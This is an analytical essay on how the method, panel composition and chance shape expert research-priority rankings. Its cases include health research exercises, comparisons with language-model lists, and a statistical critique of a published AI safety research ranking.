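| Researchers | 61 | 16 | 18 |
| Non-researchers | 30 | 14 | 15 |
| Richer countries | 53 | 17 | 17 |
| Poorer countries | 38 | 11 | 16 |

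Scorers in poorer countries had far fewer of their choices in the pooled top 20 than a random group of 38 scorers would have. The ideas they ranked fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth were all missing. A funder who saw only the pooled list would not know that these ideas had strong support in the countries where many of the programmes would run.

People who want to average the groups' scores see the differences between them mainly as errors. If each group knows something the other doesn't about whether an intervention would work, a combined score draws on both groups' knowledge, and opposite biases partly cancel out. But if the groups want different things, the average may be a compromise that neither would choose, and publishing only the average hides a decision that the funder ought to make.

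CHNRI scores from richer and poorer countries differed most on how much disease an idea could prevent and whether it would reach the worst-off. Scorers in poorer countries may know more about what is possible there, in which case pooling the scores dilutes their knowledge. They may instead be too optimistic about programmes close to their own work, and pooling would then correct for that. The scores can't show which explanation is right.

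Organisers can partly test whether groups disagree because they have different information or different values by showing each group the other's answers. People who lacked information should move towards the other group, while people with different values have less reason to. Macefield et al. (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, randomised participants to receive different feedback and found only small differences in the average ratings of single items, although health professionals tended to move towards patients' views. This is weak evidence that not knowing the other group's opinion explains much of the disagreement, and people may also move out of politeness.

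Separate rankings also have a drawback, because each group is smaller than the whole panel and its list therefore contains more chance error. Two random groups of about 45 scorers from the newborn exercise would each have about seven ideas in their top 20 that were missing from the other's, and readers could easily mistake these for real disagreements. It would be better to publish the pooled ranking with both groups' scores, and to flag only the ideas on which the groups differ by more than chance would explain.

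Organisers can also give each group equal weight, however many of its members reply. For the newborn panel, this would have increased the variance due to chance by only about 3%, because the groups were close in size. With 80 scorers in one group and 11 in the other, it would have more than doubled that variance, because the 11 would have counted for half the result. Organisers should choose the weights before they see any scores, because afterwards they will know which ideas each choice would favour.

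## The view that the method shapes the ranking

On the third view, the list of ideas, the questions experts answer about them and the rule for turning the answers into an order can change the winners even if every expert's opinion stays the same. The effect of changing criteria, weights or formulas is a matter of arithmetic, so anyone can check it by recalculating rankings from published scores. Testing other choices, such as whether experts rate or rank ideas, requires experiments, and researchers have run few.

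### How finely organisers divide the list

The organisers of a ranking exercise have to decide which proposals count as the same idea. In the pandemic exercise by Song and colleagues, the ideas in 4th, 8th and 19th place were all about keeping medical supplies from running out. If the organisers had merged them, two more ideas would have entered the top 20. In *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine* (Ahn, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 34 experts scored 157 ideas, and three closely related conditions, diabetes, blood fats and metabolic syndrome, took 1st, 4th and 5th place. The number of top-ten places a topic takes is therefore an imperfect measure of how much it matters, because it depends partly on how finely the topic was divided.

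Splitting a popular topic gives it more places on the list when scorers rate each idea separately, but can have the opposite effect when they have a fixed number of votes. *Research priorities for accelerating the achievement of three 95 HIV goals* (Dzudie, Tchounga and colleagues, 2021) describes an exercise on HIV research in Cameroon that began with 51 questions from five working groups. Meetings and teleconferences reduced these to 41 and then to 12 broad priorities, and 26 people picked and ranked their top five. The leading priority, on the effectiveness and safety of old and new HIV drugs, scored 20 out of 26 and the fifth scored 12, presumably the number of people who had each in their top five.

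If the organisers had listed old and new drugs separately, and half of the 20 supporters had voted only for old drugs and half only for new ones, each option would have received 10 votes. The most popular subject in the exercise would then have dropped to fifth place at best. Supporters could have avoided this by voting for both options, but only by giving up another choice.

None of these organisers divided the same proposals a second way, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. This effect adds to the differences between separate panels that propose their own ideas, as the two children's activity panels did in 2013.

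### Criteria and their weights

Song and colleagues published the pandemic scores for each criterion separately, which shows more clearly how criteria affect the ranking. A proposal to check whether the World Health Organization's preparedness checklist works in poorer countries came third out of 163 on feasibility and 117th overall. The top proposal overall, on scaling up vaccine and medicine production in poorer countries, came 16th on feasibility. In the traditional medicine exercise, research on interactions between herbs and drugs in older patients came first on feasibility, 15th on equity and second overall.

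Dropping one criterion can change the order. Without the equity criterion, research on faster and more accurate surveillance would have risen from third to first among the top 20 pandemic ideas. The idea on how international organisations could better support poorer countries would have fallen from second to sixth, and the idea in 20th place would have risen to 12th. The same ten ideas would still have filled the top half of the 20. Ideas from outside the top 20 might also have risen, but the main tables do not give their scores. Both rankings use the same answers from the same scorers, so none of this movement is due to chance in who took part.

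Criteria with equal weights influence a ranking unequally when their scores vary by different amounts. Among the top 20 pandemic ideas, equity scores ran from 57 to 95 and feasibility scores from 77 to 94. Each criterion counted for a fifth of the total, but equity did more than twice as much to separate these ideas. A criterion on which every idea scored 90 would have no influence, whatever its weight. Organisers can give criteria equal influence by dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation before averaging.

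Weights matter most when criteria rank the ideas differently. If two criteria put the ideas in the same order, no positive weights can change that order. But when the most useful research is also the hardest to do, for example, the weights largely decide the result, so it matters who sets them. In a current project on lung disease, *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*, local clinicians and researchers will score the ideas and local stakeholders will weight the criteria. This separates technical judgements from value judgements, at least in principle.

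If experts are given no criteria, each applies private ones, so the problem remains. Terry and colleagues report that WHO units set almost 70% of their research priorities without any criteria for ranking them, although the count printed beside this percentage, 2,110 of 2,145, is 98%. Two lists made without criteria may differ because one group considered cost and the other considered lives saved, and readers would have no way to tell.

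### Adding or multiplying

CHNRI averages its criteria, which gives the same order as adding them. Some other rankings multiply theirs, including the AI safety ranking discussed in the next section. The choice of rule reverses the order of two of the pandemic ideas, developing an index of countries' preparedness and finding ways for rich countries to give more funding. The table uses the panel's scores for whether the research would be put into practice and whether it would improve equity.

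| Idea | Put into practice | Equity | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness index | 0.762 | 0.675 | 0.719 | 0.514 |
| Funding from rich countries | 0.549 | 0.915 | 0.732 | 0.502 |

The funding idea wins on the average and the index wins on the product. If m is the average of two scores and d is half the difference between them, their product is

m² − d².

Multiplying therefore penalises uneven scores. The funding idea has the higher average, but its scores are 37 points apart, compared with 9 for the index. The gaps between the two ideas are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but is little evidence of which idea is better.

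Multiplying scores makes sense when a failure on one criterion would cancel the benefit on the other. Findings that nobody puts into practice can't make health care fairer, so multiplying fits better here. Adding scores makes more sense when each criterion has value by itself, as when a study might both train local researchers and test a drug.

A ranking based on multiplied ratings also depends on where the scale starts. If idea A is rated 5 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and idea B is rated 2 and 2, A ranks higher, with a product of 5 against 4. If the organisers had labelled the same five answers 0 to 4, B would rank higher, because A's product would be 4 × 0 = 0 and B's would be 1 × 1 = 1. Adding the ratings avoids this problem, because relabelling takes two points from both totals.

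The order of averaging and multiplying also matters. If one scorer gives an idea 1 and 0 on two criteria and another gives it 0 and 1, multiplying the averages gives 0.25, while averaging the two scorers' products gives 0. The first calculation hides that neither scorer thought the idea met both criteria.

### Rating, ranking and the form of the answer

People rate an idea by how good it seems by itself and rank it by whether they prefer it to another. *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians*, a Delphi survey on heart care in Quebec, used both methods because each has a weakness the other can offset. People often give high ratings to nearly all the items. Ranking forces them to choose, but every step down the resulting list counts as equally large.

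CHNRI's yes-or-no scores measure how many people approve of an idea, but not how strongly. For example, ten scorers might all say yes to idea X, while six of them think idea Y is the best on the list and the other four say no to it. X would score 100 and Y would score 60. If the organisers had instead asked each person to name the best idea, Y would have had six votes and X at most four.

The rule for scoring uncertain answers can change which idea ranks first. Suppose six of ten scorers say yes to idea A and four are unsure, while nine say yes to idea B and one says no. If unsure scorers enter 0.5, B scores 90 and A scores 80. If they leave the answer blank and blanks are excluded, A scores 100 and B still scores 90. Song and colleagues allowed 0.5 but discouraged it, so their scorers may not all have handled doubt in the same way.

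In the Cameroon exercise, Dzudie and colleagues had the same 26 people rank their top five priorities and then rate all 12 on a five-point scale. The two methods agreed on four of the top five, and a group of four people chose the fifth. Two top fives drawn at random from the 12 would share about two items on average, and would share four or more less than 5% of the time. The agreement was good, but the design favoured it. Anyone who strongly favoured a priority influenced both lists, and people who have just ranked a priority first are unlikely to give it a low rating.

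Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, randomly divided the 36 patients and clinicians in the Quebec survey into two groups of 18. Both groups began with the same 41 items, which everyone had helped to propose. One group rated the items from 1 to 7, and the other ranked them within nine themes. Each group then saw its own results and reconsidered a shortlist, which happened to contain 16 items in both cases.

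The two groups had the same top six and shared eight of their top ten and 11 of the 16 items on their shortlists. By chance, they would have shared about one of the top six, two of the top ten and six of the 16. Krippendorff's alpha, a reliability measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.81 for the 11 shared items. This figure leaves out the ten items that only one group shortlisted, including each group's seventh choice.

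The orders of the top six items by rating and by ranking have a rank correlation of only 0.03, though Del Grande and Kaczorowski describe them as slightly different. Personalised information about heart health, for example, was sixth by rating and second by ranking. Six items are too few to prove much, but the high alpha evidently comes from both groups putting these six above the other five, not from agreement about the order of the six.

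The trial can't show whether the method caused the differences, because only one panel used each method. A rough estimate suggests that the differences could have arisen without any effect of method. If these panelists were about as reliable as the newborn health scorers, two panels of this size using the same method would share about six of their top ten and 11 of 16. The rating and ranking groups shared at least that many.

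The ranking task may also have changed who was on the panel. Participants found ranking harder than rating, and five dropped out of the ranking group, compared with one from the rating group. That difference could be due to chance, but a more demanding method risks keeping only the most committed experts.

Smaller details of a questionnaire also affect results. In their review of earlier experiments, Del Grande and Kaczorowski note that teams led by De Meyer and Lange got widely different results when they varied the number of points on the rating scale and the threshold for consensus. A randomised trial, *Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes*, found that ratings depended on which outcomes people saw first. Nurses and male patients tended to keep later answers in line with earlier ones, while surgeons' answers moved in the opposite direction. Giving each person a random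 order, as the organisers did in Quebec and for the Afghan list, stops order effects from favouring particular items but doesn't remove them.

### Feedback between rounds

If every Delphi participant responds to the first-round results by moving their ratings the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, agreement rises but each item's average stays the same, so the ranking doesn't change.

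Organisers often give panellists the median as feedback rather than the average, and this can change the order. Suppose five people rate item A at 9, 9, 9, 1 and 1, and item B at 7, 7, 7, 6 and 6. B has the higher average, 6.6 to 5.8, but A has the higher median, 9 to 7. If everyone then moves halfway towards the median, A's average rises to 7.4 and B's only to 6.8, so A now ranks first even though it divided the panel.

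Feedback, like discussion among conference reviewers, can also make a panel look more certain than it is, because agreement rises without any new experts joining. If the first round happened to include too many enthusiasts for one item, feedback spreads their influence to the rest of the panel.

The trials have mostly found small effects. Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2015), in *Three nested RCTs of dual or single stakeholder feedback within Delphi surveys*, randomised patients and health professionals in three surveys about surgery to see either only their own group's first-round results or both groups' results separately. The type of feedback had no effect on how often people changed their ratings or by how much, and the surveys kept similar items either way. Del Grande and Kaczorowski read the full report, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled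 trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, as less clear-cut. They say feedback from all groups may have affected which items were kept and improved consensus. They add that MacLennan and colleagues found no such effect in a survey where people largely agreed from the start.

*Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development* reports a test of a stronger nudge. Everyone saw the median score for each item, and a random half were also told which items were the top five. The extra information made little difference to the share of people who rated those five highly. Both halves put more items above the threshold in the second round than in the first, which makes it harder to shorten a list.

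Every participant in both sets of trials received some feedback, so the trials compare kinds of feedback and can't show what a panel would have done without any. The trials also mainly counted items that passed a threshold, and an item can fall from first to tenth and still pass.

*The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing the outcomes that trials should measure, warns that pooled feedback, like a pooled ranking, hides disagreements between groups. It also reports that patients are more likely than professionals to call an outcome essential. A professional who moves their rating towards the pooled median may therefore be responding, without knowing it, to the number of patients on the panel.

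### Two sets of lists before a funding board

A funder may care more about which of two methods gives the more useful list than about whether the lists differ. In *Identifying research priorities for public health research to address health inequalities*, Turner, Ollerhead and Cook (2017) asked the board that chooses topics for a British public health research programme which list was more useful.

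Turner and colleagues first ran three survey rounds with public health professionals, which drew 36, 26 and 21 replies. The survey resembled a Delphi, but it collected written suggestions and fed back the most common themes. Eleven academics then proposed research questions on the food environment, the alcohol environment and the prevention of mental health problems. Turner and colleagues paired these questions with lists on the same subjects from the programme's usual sources, which included workshops, literature searches and suggestions through its website. Board members saw each pair of lists in random order without knowing which source each list came from. Twelve of the 18 members replied.

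| Topic | Preferred Delphi-like list | Preferred earlier methods | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food environment | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Alcohol environment | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Mental health | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| All topics | 9 | 22 | 5 |

The earlier methods won by 22 votes to 9. Turner and colleagues call the survey practical and productive in their conclusions but leave this result out. The total makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same 12 people voted three times and only the food result was one-sided. Some of the earlier topics came from workshops that board members had attended, so a few voters may have been choosing their own suggestions.

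The two sets of lists also came from different people, so the board's preferences can't be attributed to the method alone. Members gave inconsistent reasons for those preferences. They liked the survey's alcohol list for being more "upstream", meaning closer to the root causes of ill health, but liked the rival food list for the same quality. Three topics were too few to show whether the survey method had a characteristic strength or weakness.

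### Language models as panels

Since 2023, some organisers have compared their panel's list with one from a large language model such as ChatGPT. In July 2023, Song and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 once to list the greatest research priorities for pandemic preparedness in order of importance, and it gave 14. The model was not given the panel's 163 ideas and did not score anything against the five criteria. The researchers matched its answers to the panel's by theme.

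They found striking similarities between the panel's list and ChatGPT's. Surveillance came third on both, and ChatGPT's top two items, on vaccines and antiviral drugs, seemed to correspond to the panel's first choice. But support from the WHO and similar bodies ranked second for the panel, while the closest item on ChatGPT's list ranked eighth. Supply chains came up repeatedly in the panel's top 20 but ranked only ninth for ChatGPT. Of ChatGPT's 14 items, only the analysis of economic and social impacts had no counterpart in the panel's top 20.

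The comparison gives the panel's priorities very little support, although Song and colleagues say that it helped to confirm them. One reason is that the model's headings are so broad. ChatGPT's first item is about developing new vaccines and speeding up their approval, whereas the panel wanted research on how poorer countries could produce more vaccines and medicines. A laboratory could work on new vaccines without contributing to that research. Researchers who already knew both lists did the matching, and nobody checked how many of the 14 headings would also have matched the panel's bottom 20.

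A more basic difficulty is that the model learned from what experts had written. If specialists have overrated a topic for years, both a panel of specialists and a model trained on their papers will probably put it near the top. Their agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the specialists are right. If the panel's and the model's errors were equally large and independent, averaging the two would halve the variance of the error. If those errors instead had a correlation of 0.9, averaging would reduce the variance by only 5%.

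Rudan is more hopeful, and expects conclusions to deserve more confidence where humans and AI agree. That would be reasonable if a model had information that the panel lacked. Comparing the two could also serve as a rough check, since a panel would need to explain why its favourite topic appeared on no model's list. But Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2026) have since gone further in *Exploring variation in research priorities generated by AI tools*, citing the pandemic comparison as evidence that AI can largely replicate a "gold standard" human exercise.

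Ahn and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Grok 3 for the top ten priorities in traditional medicine. The lists again shared themes with the panel's, such as safety, chronic disease and mental health. The panel's items were much more specific. One was exercise to prevent frailty in older people, whereas ChatGPT's top item was evidence of safety and efficacy in general. Research training was second and funding third on Grok's list, and neither was in the panel's top ten.

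An organiser's choice of AI tool is also a choice of method, because it can make the list of priorities more technical or more social. Garry and colleagues gave five AI tools the same request for 20 priorities on each of four diseases, and used software to compare the meanings of the items. The lists from DeepSeek and Perplexity differed most. On Alzheimer's disease, DeepSeek proposed gene therapies and drugs against tau, a protein that builds up in the brain, while Perplexity proposed support for carers and better care. The contrast persisted three weeks later and with a reworded request, so it was not just random variation between answers.

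A pilot study in pathology, *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, came closer to using models as scorers by having them replace a Delphi panel. Every model and setting produced more agreement than the human panel had. Repeated answers by similar systems would be expected to agree, so this isn't evidence of better judgement. The study also lists cases where a human panel is preferable, adapted from ChatGPT's output. One is new topics on which a model may lack up-to-date knowledge, and many research priorities are topics of this kind.

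No model in these comparisons scored a panel's full list of research ideas on the panel's own criteria, so they don't show whether a model's ranking would match the panel's. Organisers could test this by having a model score the 163 pandemic ideas and calculating the rank correlation with the human scores. They would then need to compare that figure with the correlation between two random halves of the human panel. Newer models may well do better than those tested so far, but a close match would still partly reflect their training material.

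### What a fair comparison needs

Rudan and Sheikh proposed in December 2025 that researchers test different methods on identical tasks. Their untested hypotheses include that scoring techniques differ systematically and that CHNRI gives more reproducible rankings than unstructured panels. They also predict that methods involving the public will favour different kinds of ideas, and that experts and language models together will be more consistent than experts alone. After almost 20 years, Rudan still regards CHNRI's advantage in reproducibility as a hypothesis to be tested. Yet reports of individual exercises often describe the method as replicable without any attempt at replication.

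A fair test of the method's effect would give every expert the same list of ideas, in the same words. The organisers would assign experts to methods at random, so that neither method attracted more academics or more patient people. They would also need at least two separate panels for each method. Differences between panels that use the same method are due to chance, so only disagreement beyond that can be put down to the method.

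With 80 experts, for example, the organisers could form four panels of 20, two to rate the ideas and two to rank them. If the experts were as reliable as the newborn health scorers, two panels using the same method would correlate at about 0.79. Suppose panels using different methods correlated at 0.71. Dividing 0.71 by 0.79 gives 0.90, an estimate of how well the two methods would agree if each had an unlimited number of scorers. If the two methods differ in reliability, the divisor is the square root of the product of their same-method correlations. With only one panel for each method, the organisers would see just the 0.71 and might blame the method for disagreement that was mostly due to chance.

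The same subtraction works for a top-20 list. If panels using the same method share 11 ideas and panels using different methods share nine, the method accounts for about two of the 11 ideas on which the different-method panels disagree.

The list should be long, because chance would typically move each of these correlations by about 0.03 with 200 ideas but by almost 0.09 with 20. A drop from 0.79 to 0.71 would therefore stand out with the longer list but could easily be due to chance with the shorter one. Ranking 200 ideas at once is impractical, so the ranking panels would have to pick the best and worst from small sets, as the respondents did in Rudd and Fleishman's survey. The organisers should also report how many people drop out because of each method.

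An experiment like this is needed only for choices that could change people's answers, such as scales, question order and feedback. To compare different weights, or adding scores with multiplying them, organisers can apply each rule to the scores they already have and publish a list of the ideas that change rank.

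## How stable the published AI safety ranking is

The most detailed ranking of AI safety research comes from *Expert Survey*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research into 105 areas in 20 categories, and believe they were the first to rank such a list by expert judgement. They invited 515 researchers, and the 53 who took part between December 2024 and March 2025 made 546 assessments, about five per area. In the newborn health exercise, by contrast, 91 people scored the whole list.

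Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and skipped any areas within them that they didn't know. For each remaining area, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either statement and ranked the other 76.

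| Rank | Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
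| 4 | Monitoring AI agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional, because the sample was modest and coverage was uneven. The calculations below use their published figures to estimate how uncertain the ranking is, but O'Brien and colleagues did not make these calculations.

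### What one respondent could change

Forecasting new abilities ranked first with a score of 21.25, and all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have fallen to 19.83 and its rank to third. If one of the four tractability ratings had also been a point lower, it would have scored 18.67 and ranked fifth. If only two people had rated its importance, it would have had too few ratings to be ranked.

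Three identical ratings are weak evidence of consensus. If only half of the qualified experts would give an area a 5, three chosen at random would all do so one time in eight. With 76 areas on the list, a few are likely to get raters who happen to score them higher than qualified experts would on average.

This luck should push areas with few ratings towards both ends of the ranking, because averages of three or four answers vary more than averages of ten or fifteen. The results fit this, since areas with four or fewer importance ratings make up 13 of the 20 areas in the top ten and bottom ten, but only 16 of the 56 in between. Some of these areas may belong at the extremes, but a funder who reads from the top will find a disproportionate number of areas that few people rated.

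The ranking depends more on which ratings are included than on how they are combined. Adding the two averages instead of multiplying them would leave the same five areas at the top. Leaving out tractability would move access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that define it), from 44th to joint third, and cyberattack testing down to joint 11th. A funder with more money or patience than the survey assumed might prefer that order. O'Brien and colleagues also publish a separate list of important areas that seemed hard to advance with $10 million.

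O'Brien and colleagues also seem to have printed the wrong version of their main list. They say it contains the 15 most promising areas with averages of at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 average 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. Applying the rule also gives 15 areas, with the areas ranked 16th and 19th replacing those two. The printed list has evaluation methodology 14th, but elsewhere they describe it as 12th, which is its place on the correctly filtered list.

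### Rough ranges for six areas

If I is an area's average importance and T its average tractability, the standard error of their product is roughly the square root of

T² × (variance of importance ratings / number of ratings) + I² × (variance of tractability ratings / number of ratings).

O'Brien and colleagues give these variances for only 15 areas: the five with the most reported agreement and the ten with the least. The table shows the formula's results for three areas from each group, with a range of two standard errors either way. The last column shows where each area would rank at each end of its range if every other score stayed the same.

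| Area | Ratings | Score | Rough range | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 19.7 | 16.8–22.6 | 1st to 16th |
| Finding hidden capabilities | 16 | 18.6 | 17.0–20.2 | 2nd to 16th |
| Multi-agent security | 6–7 | 18.3 | 15.4–21.2 | 2nd to 25th |
| Datacentre security | 7 | 14.2 | 8.1–20.3 | 2nd to 71st |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 13.1 | 8.1–18.1 | 10th to 71st |
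| Hardware-integrated monitoring | 6–7 | 12.5 | 7.0–18.0 | 11th to 73rd |

The ranges are probably too narrow, especially for areas with only six or seven ratings. The calculation treats a person's importance and tractability ratings as unrelated, but someone keen on an area may well rate it high on both. The first three areas are among those with the least reported disagreement, so they aren't typical of the top of the list.

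Of the top five areas, only agent monitoring has published variances, but some of the others' individual ratings can be worked out because the maximum rating is 5. An average of 4.75 from four people must be three 5s and a 4, and an average of 4.67 from three people must be two 5s and a 4. Averages this close to the maximum force the variance to be low, so the variance partly duplicates the score, as the agreement statistic does in CHNRI reports.

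### How reliable an average of three or four ratings is

O'Brien and colleagues don't report the single-scorer reliability that the Spearman–Brown formula requires. With the newborn exercise's estimate of 0.16 in its place, the formula gives a panel reliability of about 0.36 for an area with three ratings, 0.43 with four, 0.63 with nine and 0.75 with 16. The resulting figure for the whole list is roughly 0.5.

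This means a second survey of the same design, run at the same time with different experts, would produce scores that correlate at about 0.5 with the first survey's. Under the normal model, the two surveys would share one or two of their top five areas and six or seven of their top 15. Chance alone would give an overlap of three in the top 15, so the ranking contains real information, but more than half of the top 15 would differ.

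The borrowed newborn figure may be too low for the AI list. The list covers areas as different as bioweapons testing and the mathematics of neural networks, and larger real differences make a list easier to rank. People were also rating subjects they knew, on a scale that recorded more than yes, no or undecided. But the figure may also be too high, because it leaves out differences in how leniently people rate. Those differences matter here because different people rated different areas.

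The importance scores allow a rough check of the newborn figure. The averages for the 76 areas have a variance of about 0.44. If individual ratings of a typical area had a variance of 1, which is between the published extremes, chance would account for about 0.19 of that 0.44 and differences between areas for the other 0.25. The reliability of a single rating would then be 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. It would be 0.30 if the typical variance were 0.7, and 0.10 if it were 1.5. The newborn figure is therefore plausible, but the check covers only importance, and some of the variance it attributes to differences between areas may come from differences between the people who rated each area.

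### Different people rated different areas

Three of the top five areas (the tests for CBRN weapons, deception and cyberattacks) belong to one category and have three or four ratings each. Respondents chose a category and then saw all its areas, so the same three or four people almost certainly rated all three tests.

If these people were half a point more generous than the average respondent on both questions, correcting for that would move CBRN testing from second to 18th, deception from third to joint 19th, and cyberattack testing from fifth to joint 27th. The published results don't show whether they were more generous. More ratings from the same few people wouldn't resolve this, because their leniency would affect every area in their category.

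Enthusiasm for one's own field causes the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues began by inviting the first author of each paper they had picked as an example of an area, and asked people to rate what they knew best. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but those who have spent years on a subject probably think it matters more than most other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they couldn't check for it because responses were anonymous.

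Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this kind of self-selection. They showed each of 524 machine learning researchers five issues drawn at random from a list of 13 and asked how important it was to manage each one carefully. If everyone answered, each issue got about 200 ratings, and people who tend to give high ratings would have been spread across the issues by chance. With a list of 105 technical areas, though, most experts would draw several they knew little about. Random assignment also can't separate issues that people rate about equally. Nearly all the issues in this survey averaged about 2.5 out of 3, and only competition between the United States and China was far below the rest.

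Comparisons within a category are safer because they mostly involve the same people. The three or four people who ranked forecasting new abilities first gave the theoretical limits of transformers, the design behind most language models, a score of only 8.6, which ranked 70th. In the category on cybersecurity for AI models, about four people ranked measuring cyber threats ninth and preventing models from copying themselves to outside computers 58th. Neither group rated everything in its field highly, but these scores don't show whether another four people would have made the same distinctions.

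Twenty-four of the 29 dropped areas belong to five categories that were dropped entirely: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and safety in systems other than language models. O'Brien and colleagues invited about equal numbers of experts across categories, and 45 more when some categories attracted few replies, but still too few people rated these areas to rank them. Their absence therefore doesn't mean that they ranked low. O'Brien and colleagues say that all the multi-agent areas came in the top 30 "out of 105", but only 76 areas were ranked.

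### Evaluation high, theory low

O'Brien and colleagues emphasize the broad pattern more than individual ranks. By their count, nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, while learning theory ranked near the bottom. Averaging ratings over several areas should remove some chance error, but less if the same few people rated them all.

The low position of learning theory is the less well-supported half of the pattern. The four areas in the category on understanding deep learning came 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th, with three ratings each, presumably from the same three people. If one of them had answered 1 to everything, the other two would have given the four areas an average promise of about 11, still well below the leaders. But without that person's ratings, the theoretical foundations of deep learning would have risen from 68th to about 22nd. Enthusiasm for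 their own field can't explain the low scores, since the raters had chosen this category as their own.

Areas with more raters allow a better test. Four areas on how to evaluate AI systems had 14 to 16 ratings each and an average score of 16.7. Six areas in the category on theoretical foundations and provable safety had 10 to 12 ratings each and an average score of 10.7. The evaluation areas scored about 0.6 points higher on importance and 1.0 higher on tractability.

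The evaluation specialists may just have given more generous ratings. The published variances for two areas in each group give a rough upper limit on how much leniency could have varied. Even if all the disagreement in those areas came from leniency, the gap would be about two standard errors for tractability, but only a little more than one for importance. So there is fairly good evidence that experts expected $10 million to achieve more in evaluation, but much weaker evidence that they thought evaluation mattered more.

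The wording of the tractability question probably widened the gap. Two years is enough to build a set of tests but may not be enough to prove a useful theorem. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their definitions put long-term research at a disadvantage, and a larger panel would not have removed that disadvantage.

A separate survey found a similar pattern, and it avoided the problem of different raters for different areas because all respondents rated the same list of research directions. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the 2024 responses of about 125 researchers in alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue intended goals). They were most excited about evaluation and interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and least excited about theory. The respondents were a different and probably less senior group,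 since they volunteered after seeing posts on two online forums and were mostly under 30. AE Studio prefers neglected approaches, including theory, and warned against concluding that people should stop working on them.

The two surveys don't agree about interpretability. In the IAPS ranking, validating interpretability methods came 13th, but the foundations of interpretability came 55th and the analysis of features and circuits (the parts of a model that produce its behaviour) came 60th. Respondents also disagreed strongly about the last two. The surveys' agreement on evaluation is more encouraging, and black-box evaluation was also one of the three most popular directions in the 17 interviews in *What should AI safety be trying to achieve*. But people in a small field read the same papers and often know what their colleagues think, so three groups with similar views provide less evidence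 than three independent groups would. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, for example, predicted their community's priorities accurately.

IAPS's funding advice doesn't always match the pattern. Its *Expert Survey* page recommends dangerous-capability evaluations, scalable oversight tools and multi-agent research as short-term investments with "strong expert consensus". Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. The five areas in the survey's scalable oversight category ranked between 32nd and 69th, with eight to ten ratings each. IAPS may have meant agent monitoring, which ranked fourth.

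### Comparing the ranking with other lists

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that invited 92 experts to judge 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% at least somewhat agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues say their own results corroborate this finding, but whether companies should run a test is a different question from whether the test needs more research. A company may need to run a test that already works well, and more research on that test would add little. Agreement was also 98% for risk assessments before release, outside audits, restrictions on use and red teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), so the figure can't help rank these practices.

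*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release, but gives no ranking. A planning committee that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell drafted it from earlier research agendas and revised it with feedback from more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Most of the survey's leading areas have a counterpart in the document, but because it is so broad, so do many low-ranked areas.

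The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, calls for harder tests of cyber capabilities and studies of how much models help people trying to make biological weapons. These match the survey's fifth- and second-ranked areas. But it also calls for methods that make openly released models permanently "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and the survey's closest area, targeted changes to model behaviour, ranked 67th of 76. That area had only four or five ratings, so its low rank may not reflect real disagreement. Either way, an area's inclusion in the Consensus is little guide to its place in a ranking.

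In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a larger panel, of 272 experts, about 24 kinds of risk rather than areas of research. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm, even if organisations took practical precautions, above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Weapons and cyberattacks match two of the top five research areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. Concentration of power matches one of the 29 areas they dropped for lack of ratings, so it is missing from the research ranking. Even if the risks and research areas matched perfectly, research on a bigger risk isn't always more worthwhile, because the problem may be harder to solve or already well funded.

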